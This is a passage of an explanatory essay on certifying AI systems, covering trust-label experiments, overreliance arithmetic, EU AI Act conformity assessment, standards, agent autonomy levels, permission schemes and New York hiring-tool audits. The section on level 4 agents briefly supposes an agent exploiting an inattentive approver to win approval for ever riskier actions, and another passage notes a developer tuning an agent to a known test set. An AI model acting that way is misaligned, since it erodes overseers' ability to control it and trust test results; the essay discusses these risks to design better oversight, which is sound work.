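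de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used a stronger design, in which different people saw the system with and without a label. In three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants, they described fictional AI systems, such as one called MyJob that decides which applicants get an interview. Trust in the system's competence, on a scale from 1 to 7, was higher with a label by 0.95 points in the first experiment and 0.77 in the third. In the second it was 2.06 points higher with a simple seal and 2.63 points higher with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The label also made people more willing to use the systems.

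The third experiment, with a sample roughly representative of the British population, also tested how a seal on one system affects ratings of a competitor. Participants rated two systems. Those who saw a label on the first rated the competence of the second, which had no label, 0.30 points lower than participants who saw no labels. A seal could therefore hurt a small company that has a good system but can't afford an audit.

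This experiment probably exaggerates the effect too, because people in the comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label". On a real website, an uncertified system would have no label, and most visitors wouldn't notice its absence.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reported that seals generally did not affect people's trust in AI systems, but trust did increase if people trusted the institution that issued the seal.

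In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) also looked at behaviour. They asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest as much of it as they liked. Each person got a certified human adviser, a software adviser without any assurance, one with a certificate from TÜV (the German organisation best known for inspecting cars), or one with a formal verification. A formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property for every possible input, for example that it never offers a risky portfolio to a cautious client.

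| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested |
|---|---|---|
| Software, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Software, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Software, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three software advisers could easily be due to chance. The proof's one clear effect was that people felt they understood the software better. This is slightly worrying, because they had learned that someone had checked it but very little about how it chose investments.

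### The trust tipping point

Research on web shops offers one explanation for these conflicting results. In *Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point*, Adam, Niehage and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with 240 people and found that a seal made a website seem more trustworthy only if the site had seemed fairly untrustworthy before. Above a certain level of perceived trustworthiness, the "trust tipping point", the seal had no significant effect. Adam, Lins and colleagues later found that above that level, certifications didn't make people more likely to register with a website either. According to Tausch and colleagues, Wischnewski's team used this idea to explain why their own seals had no general effect.

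The idea is plausible, since a seal can't reassure someone who wasn't worried. It also fits the Swiss survey, where trust rose more for hiring and diagnosis than for music and maps. But it doesn't fit the other results well. In the inheritance experiment, the unlabelled software adviser scored 3.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the seal had no effect. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, unlabelled systems scored 4.27 for competence on a scale from 1 to 7, and the seal had a clear effect. Both scores are 54% of the way up their scales. The Swiss respondents' trust in low-stakes uses also rose, though it was already 67%.

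These scales used different questions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. A more direct problem comes from a single experiment in which de Almeida and colleagues compared high and low stakes. People trusted the competence of the high-stakes systems less, so they should have responded more to the label, but its effect was about the same.

Differences in method probably explain at least as much. The largest effects come from studies that explained the label at length or told the comparison group that the system had no label. Wischnewski and colleagues found that the issuer matters too, although the well-known TÜV name made little difference for the software adviser. For now, the tipping point is a reasonable guess about when seals won't work, but it doesn't reconcile the conflicting results.

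### When more trust means more mistakes

Most of these researchers count an increase in trust as a success for the label. For the person who relies on the system, more trust is a success only if the system is trustworthy, and a label that raises trust may also raise overreliance.

Suppose a clerk accepts 90% of a machine's right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. The bank then tells her that the machine has earned a seal, and she relaxes. She now accepts 97% of the right recommendations and 85% of the wrong ones. The formula for the joint accuracy of a machine and its reviewer shows what happens:

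| Machine alone | Clerk without the seal | Clerk with the seal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88.8% |
| 60% | 70% | 64.2% |

With the better machine, the seal leads her to accept 63 more right recommendations and 25 more wrong ones in every 1,000 cases, so the bank makes 38 more right decisions. With the worse machine, she accepts 42 more right recommendations and 100 more wrong ones, so the bank makes 58 fewer right decisions. The seal does more good than harm only if the machine is right more than about 78% of the time.

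In both cases, the seal makes the clerk behave more like the machine. That helps when the machine does better alone than she does with it, and hurts when her judgment was improving the results. By the accuracy test, her reliance gets worse either way, because the gap between the rates at which she accepts right and wrong recommendations shrinks from 30 percentage points to 12.

The Swiss criteria set no minimum accuracy, so the worse machine could hold the label as well as the better one. People may not realise this. The seal made participants rate MyJob as more competent, even in the experiments where it was just a logo with a short explanation. Tausch and colleagues cite research from the early days of online shopping in which a seal for a website's business and security practices raised customers' expectations of the products.

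The clerk's figures are invented, and real people may not change their behaviour this much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that people with high trust in an AI accept more of its wrong recommendations. If so, a seal that raises trust could lead people to accept more bad advice. But the link between stated trust and behaviour varies. It was weak in the experiment on predicting university dropouts, while in the inheritance experiment trust correlated moderately (0.46) with the sum people invested. The flattery warnings lowered trust but barely changed how much the advice influenced people.

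In one study, 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study by the vendor OwnYourAI, certificates at first raised people's trust and made them less vigilant. Both effects shrank once people had used the system and seen how reliable it was.

So experience can correct people's trust in a misleading seal, at least where they find out about mistakes. A shopper soon notices if a smart fridge orders too much milk. The loan clerk doesn't find out which of her refusals were mistakes, so her misplaced trust could last for years.

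### What a better label would have to show

The obvious improvement is to put an accuracy figure on the label. A clerk who knows that a machine is wrong in 40 cases out of 100 has a reason to keep checking its output, whatever seal it carries. The figure would have to apply to her task and to the people she deals with. It would also go out of date whenever the provider changed the model, which may be much more often than every three years.

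But she can use an accuracy figure only to judge how much to trust the machine overall. If she trusts it more, she will tend to accept more of its recommendations, both right and wrong. To tell them apart, she needs to know where the machine goes wrong.

Suppose the better machine makes 60 of its 100 errors among the 200 applicants who have recently changed jobs. A label warning of this might lead the clerk to check those 200 files closely, accepting 90% of the right recommendations and only 30% of the wrong ones. She could relax on the other 800, as before. If she acted on the warning in this way, her overall accuracy would be about 91%, compared with 88.8% with the plain seal and 90% for the machine alone.

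It is unclear whether people would read such a label. Some interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels that display a model's performance figures, worried that ordinary users would find the figures overwhelming or uninteresting. A label may not be able to hold much more than a sentence like "wrong for 5 in 100 applicants, but for 30 in 100 who have just changed jobs".

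None of these experiments gave people a public label with a system's error rate and typical failures and then counted how many right and wrong outputs they accepted. The closest is the trial in which physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, and made better diagnoses. But a traffic light that changes with every case is part of the software rather than a label. The frank introduction to the skin cancer system was more like a label, since people saw it once, at the start. However, that experiment measured only trust.

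Unlike the clerk, the loan applicant doesn't choose which outputs to accept, so she needs a different figure. If she has to decide whether to contest a refusal, it would help to know how often the bank reverses contested refusals. A notice stating that 30 of every 100 contested refusals end in a loan would give her a good reason to try. Banks may not want to publish this figure, since a high one could look like an admission that the score is bad. A figure near zero should worry her more, because either the score is almost perfect or nobody is really reviewing the complaints.

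## Certification of systems, organisations and autonomy levels

Customers can't check the error rate on a label themselves, so they can trust it only as much as the test that produced it. A certificate's value likewise depends on what the examiner examined and who paid for the work.

### Four kinds of certificate

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job and uses an AI agent to pick 12 people to interview. It could show the applicants four different certificates:

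| Subject of the certificate | What the examiner checks | What an applicant still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Whether the agent meets technical and legal requirements | Whether the recruiters use it properly |
| The organisation | Whether the company has procedures for managing its AI systems | Whether this particular agent is any good |
| A person | Whether a recruiter has the necessary knowledge or skill | Whether she has time to use it |
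| The autonomy level | How far the agent can act without its user | Whether it picks the right people |

Certificates for people are the most familiar kind. In 2017 CNIL suggested a "permit" for professionals who use algorithms. The AI Act requires overseers to be competent and trained, but it does not require them to pass an exam. An exam would also need repeating. In aviation, pilots need a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft, and they usually may not carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A recruiter who passed a course on automation bias three years ago has given much less evidence of current competence.

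### Who checks a product under the AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. This will apply to recruitment tools from December 2027. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the type of system determines who does the checking:

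- **Recruitment, credit scoring and most other listed uses.** The provider checks its own system and no outside body takes part.
- **Biometric systems, such as face recognition.** The provider may check its own system if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has designated. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.
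- **Products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices.** The provider follows the procedure in that law, which often involves a notified body.

So systems that reject people for jobs and loans can go on sale without anyone outside the provider having to examine them. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the three parts of the provider's own check from the Act. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the legal requirements, compares the technical documentation with the rules for high-risk systems, and verifies that its development process and later monitoring match the documentation.

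Lawmakers limited outside checks at first because professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with risks such as discrimination. The European Commission can later require notified bodies to check the other listed uses, depending on how well self-checking works and whether enough qualified bodies exist.

After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, in digital form if the product is software. The mark is the provider's claim that the system meets the EU's requirements, not a quality grade or an official approval. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the mark, so a recruitment tool with a CE mark but no number was assessed only by its provider. The mark still has some value, because authorities can demand the documentation and fine providers that breach their duties up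 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Even regulated products don't always need an outside check. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council explain that manufacturers can still rely on official standards instead of a notified body where product law allows it. The amendment also lets existing notified bodies for these products assess AI for 18 months, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to such products, so these bodies will probably need a designation under the AI Act by the time most manufacturers want their help.

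### Technical standards

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and "effective" human oversight, terms too vague for an engineer to build from. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them for ten areas, including human oversight.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

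The work took longer than planned, so CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation of national members and other interested parties had a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. If the vote is skipped, comments from the consultation go into the next version, so providers may follow a standard with known flaws for some time.

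The first standard, EN 18286, covers a provider's quality management system, which is how it organises and documents its work. A company could follow the standard closely and still sell a mediocre shortlisting agent, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates somewhat when it claims that the standard "changes everything". Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The standard on cybersecurity is still a draft, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of January 2027.

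Standards can also settle political questions. A standard on human oversight might determine how many files a clerk may reasonably review in an hour, and one on data quality might determine how much worse a system may perform for women than for men. A complainant argued to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standard-setting process wasn't inclusive, transparent or accountable enough. The Ombudsman noted that CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. She found no maladministration by the Commission but called for more openness from the standards bodies (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November).

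### ISO/IEC 42001 and the well-run organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies to organisations that develop or use AI. To meet it, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess how its systems could affect people, and address the risks it finds. It must also compare its safeguards with the 38 listed in the standard and justify any it leaves out. Finally, it must audit itself and correct any problems.

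ISO writes the AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but doesn't issue certificates. Independent certification bodies issue them after an audit. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what these auditors need to know.

The certificate doesn't show how well any single system works. A company might have one shortlisting tool that wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants and another that wrongly rejects 30%. Both could fall under the same certificate if the company has measured them, recorded the risks and had a responsible manager accept them, because the standard sets no maximum error rate. The company also chooses which activities the certificate covers, so the logo it displays might apply only to a software team in another country.

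A business choosing a supplier can still expect a certified one to know which AI systems it runs, have someone in charge of each and keep records that help when a customer complains. But the certificate doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, which is one reason the EU wanted its own quality management standard.

### Five roles for an agent's user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certifying how far an agent acts alone. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats this as a choice developers can make separately from the agent's capability. For example, a highly capable agent can have low autonomy if it has to ask its user before every step.

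Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user. For the company with 400 applicants, they might look like this:

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the recruiter does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Summarises a CV or searches for a qualification when asked | Plans the work, reads the applications and makes the choices |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and reads some of the applications | Reads the others, edits the agent's work and can take over at any time |
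| 3. Consultant | Plans the selection and draws up the list, asking for advice along the way | Explains, for example, how much a career break should matter, and requests changes |
| 4. Approver | Draws up the list and the rejection emails alone | Helps if the agent gets stuck, and approves consequential steps such as sending the emails |
| 5. Observer | Rejects and invites people without asking | Can read the log and switch the agent off |

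Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes tasks that require expertise, level 2 where people want to keep or develop a skill, and level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but can imagine exceptions, such as an agent in a closed simulation or a task so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

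By this advice, an agent that rejects job applicants should probably stay at level 1 or 2. A level 5 agent would also be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to override individual outputs, because the recruiter could only switch the whole agent off.

The levels do not guarantee human oversight, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI system. If the company's personnel chatbot requests a list from the shortlisting agent and then approves it, the agent could hold a level 4 certificate without any human approval. A certificate meant to protect applicants would have to specify that the approver is a person.

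Autonomy levels could at least make people's role clearer to them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that researchers and companies use "agent" for very different systems, and cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) argues that without such levels, regulators risk applying the same rules to an agent that follows a fixed workflow and one that acts independently. But autonomy is only one of the paper's four dimensions, alongside an agent's effect on its environment, the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can do. An autonomy level alone might not distinguish an agent that sorts holiday photos from one that rejects job applicants.

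### The autonomy case and the certificate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Feng and colleagues want developers to prepare something similar, an autonomy case, to show that an agent operates at a certain level and no higher. They describe this procedure:

1. The developer gives an independent body a working copy of the agent, along with the autonomy case.
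2. The body runs its own private tests to see whether the agent behaves as described.
3. If it does, the body issues a certificate for that level. If not, the developer has to revise the agent, the case or both.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. For the shortlisting agent at level 3, the autonomy case might include logs from 200 trial selections in which it always consulted a recruiter before ranking anyone, and a description of the software block that stops it from sending emails.

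The certificate applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. If the developer swaps the model or gives the agent access to the company's email system, the certificate needs to be renewed, which can be quicker if the change is minor. This is stricter than a certificate that lasts three years regardless of such changes.

Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help evaluators focus on long-term planning in level 4 and 5 agents, and on how level 2 and 3 agents ask for feedback. Certificates could help someone combining several agents avoid a team of level 1 agents that all wait for instructions, or a team of level 5 agents that hardly communicate and are difficult to steer. They could also correct a mistake companies make in their safety policies, where they often assess whether a model can complete a dangerous task alone, although an agent that needs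 one click from its user is about as risky.

### Assisted evaluation

Ordinary benchmarks measure how many tasks an agent completes, but not how much help it asks for. Feng and colleagues therefore propose assisted evaluation, in which a user is available to help and testers look for the least user involvement that lets the agent reach a chosen success rate.

Suppose the testers give the shortlisting agent 100 past vacancies and count a shortlist as successful if it includes at least 10 of the 12 people a panel of experienced recruiters would invite. They want a success rate of 90%. The agent succeeds 78 times working alone, 82 times when a recruiter approves or rejects its steps, and 91 times when it can also consult her. It needs a consultant to reach 90%, so the testers assign it to level 3.

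The result depends heavily on the target. If the testers had accepted 75%, the agent would have reached level 5 in the first round. A demanding tester would therefore report a lower level of autonomy than a lenient one for the same behaviour.

A more serious problem is that an agent can get a lower autonomy level because it is incompetent rather than restrained. An agent might need a recruiter's advice to draw up a good shortlist but still be able to send out a bad one without asking. The evaluation would put it at level 3 because it performs badly alone, but in practice it could reject 388 people before anyone noticed. Feng and colleagues insist that autonomy is separate from capability, but this test partly measures capability. To certify a maximum level, the testers should also give the agent opportunities to act without permission and check that it doesn't take them.

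### The approver who doesn't look

At level 4 the agent asks before it takes important steps, but the user may approve them without checking them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and list how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question. They also worry that an agent with the wrong aims could exploit an inattentive user by gradually getting approval for riskier actions, and that agents may not reliably recognise which actions need approval.

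If the recruiter approves all 388 rejection emails with one click, the agent is in effect working at level 5. Its certificate is still accurate because the agent asked for approval, but the applicants are no better protected than if it hadn't, and the company can cite the click as evidence of human involvement.

Level 3 is less prone to this problem, because a recruiter can click "approve" without thinking but would find it harder to answer a question about career breaks that way. She might still answer carelessly, and an agent that asks too many questions would wear her out. Certifiers could look at what users do at each level, such as how often they change something and whether they notice planted errors, but they would then be testing more than the agent.

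### Separating capability from permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) present a related system that they developed for internal use at the oil company ExxonMobil. They grade each AI system twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows it to do. They compare this to how an employee may be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's approval.

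The five capability levels run from a tool that recognises patterns (C1) to a system that could run a whole operation (C5). The five permission levels describe the human role:

- **A1, "hands on".** People do the work and call on the agent for single tasks.
- **A2, "instructions on".** The agent gives advice and people carry out every action.
- **A3, "eyes on".** The agent acts under supervision. People approve its actions, or the company must be able to reverse them or limit the damage.
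- **A4, "mind on".** People set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps.
- **A5, "mind off".** People set policies and the agent runs on its own within them.

A system's capability sets the highest permission level it can receive. The company then asks whether the risk is acceptable at that level and, if it isn't, moves down one level and asks again. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

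Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of C4 but is permitted only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only give advice (A2), because installing the wrong equipment in a well is hard to undo.

The shortlisting agent could probably reach C4. But rejections are hard to reverse, because an applicant may have taken another job by the time someone finds a mistake, so a cautious company would set the permission at A2. A company that held all rejection emails for a week while a recruiter reviewed them might reasonably allow A3.

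Zheng and colleagues criticise earlier schemes for often mixing up capability and authority. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability, so the criticism isn't quite fair to them, though their evaluation method blurs the line. A clearer difference is that Feng and colleagues want an outsider to certify how the developer built the agent, while at ExxonMobil the organisation that uses the agent decides how far to trust it. ExxonMobil's approach takes better account of the consequences, since the same agent may be harmless in one department and dangerous in another. But the company is judging its own risks, and an employer may accept a risk that the applicants it rejects would not.

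Both systems are also based on the assumption that people supervise an agent more safely when it has fewer permissions. At A2, Zheng and colleagues expect that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers often won't. The two examples show how the company sets permissions, but there are no figures on whether this prevented any errors.

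### New York's compulsory audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

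The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 of 200 men (20%) and 27 of 180 women (15%), the impact ratio for women is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The audit also doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.

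In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The others may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Employers decide whether their tools do this, and one that gives its recruiters the final say may conclude that it needs no audit. Wright and colleagues call the absence of a report "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or uses no such tool.

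Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but employers with worse results also had an incentive to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. When the auditors made test calls about the tools to the city's hotline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

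Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because candidates who don't get a notice usually don't know that a tool rejected them. The narrow definition also gives employers a reason to add a recruiter who approves everything. The EU has partly avoided this problem. A provider that considers a system in a listed area exempt from the high-risk rules must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council simplified this registration in 2026 but kept it, so authorities can at least see who claims to be exempt.

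### Paying one's own examiner

Employers in New York and companies that want an ISO certificate choose and pay their own auditors. A strict auditor may therefore lose customers to a more lenient competitor.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect how accurately they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors found only 7% of plants above the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

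The problem comes from how companies hire auditors, and it has a fairly cheap solution. A regulator could collect fees from the providers of hiring software, assign the auditors and repeat some of their tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team can easily repeat a chimney measurement, because two competent auditors might disagree about whether a shortlist was good. It would work best for tests with a clear result, such as whether an agent sends emails without permission.

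### Systems that change after the check

A certificate describes a system on the day of the test. If a developer updates its agent every month and each certification takes six weeks, the certificate will cover an old version by the time it is issued. An annual audit, like New York's audit of hiring tools, leaves even more time for changes. Even if the tool stays the same, one that worked well for experienced accountants may fail when the company starts hiring graduates.

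Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. But if a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented during the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption makes sense for small adjustments within fixed limits, since reassessing each one would make such systems impractical to sell. But it also gives providers a reason to describe the planned changes as broadly as possible, and no outside body checks the description for recruitment tools.

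The best reply is to make tests easy to repeat. A certifier could keep a set of 1,000 applications, run every new version of the agent on them overnight, and examine a version more closely only if the results changed. The certifier would have to keep the set secret and replace it regularly, because a developer who knew the applications could tune the agent to them.

### Good procedures and bad products

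Examiners often check procedures because they are easier to check than results. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, approved the company's quality management system. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after women around the world had received the implants. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that, under the rules of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong.

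EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 have the same weakness, since both concern how an organisation works rather than the results its systems produce. Certifying procedures is reasonable for rare or unforeseen failures. Nobody can measure in advance how a system will handle a problem that hasn't occurred, but an examiner can check whether the provider records complaints and has someone who can withdraw a faulty version. For ordinary errors, such as overlooking a qualification, a certifier can test the system, so there is little excuse for checking only the paperwork.

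### Testing people and machine together

Even a perfect test of a system leaves out the people who use it. The two loan clerks in the earlier example used the same system, which would have had the same certificate at both banks, but one clerk lowered its accuracy and the other raised it.

The AI Act makes the provider responsible for the conformity assessment, and the provider doesn't employ the recruiters who will use its agent. The employer must assign trained overseers but doesn't have to show beforehand that they catch mistakes. Green's proposal would require government agencies to provide such evidence, and a certifier could ask a company for it too.

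A large employer can afford such a test. The most important figure is the share of wrong recommendations that the recruiters accept, and estimating it to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 wrong recommendations. If the certifier hides these among 900 right ones and a recruiter needs three minutes for each file, the test takes 50 hours, or €2,000 at €40 an hour. Ten recruiters could share the work, but the result would then describe the team rather than each recruiter. The certifier should also count how many right recommendations the recruiters reject, because a team that rejects everything would catch every error.

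A small company that hires five people a year can't do this. The provider could instead test its agent with recruiters from several customers, as makers of medical devices do with typical users. For those device tests, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. Testing the agent this way would show whether ordinary recruiters can supervise it, but not whether a particular company gives its recruiters enough time to do so.

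Recruiters who know that a certifier is watching will probably read more carefully than usual, so the planted files should arrive unannounced over several months. The certificate should expire when the agent changes substantially or much of the team leaves. Some employees will dislike being tested this way, and an employer could use the results to blame recruiters for a workload that makes careful reading impossible. Publishing the average time per file alongside the results would make it harder to blame them unfairly.

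Planted errors also have to be visible in the file, such as a required licence the agent has overlooked. Bias is usually invisible in a single application, because each rejection can look reasonable by itself. To find it, the certifier could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare which applicants the recruiters and the agent together invite. New York's auditors compare selection rates for the tool alone, so they would miss any bias the recruiters add afterwards.
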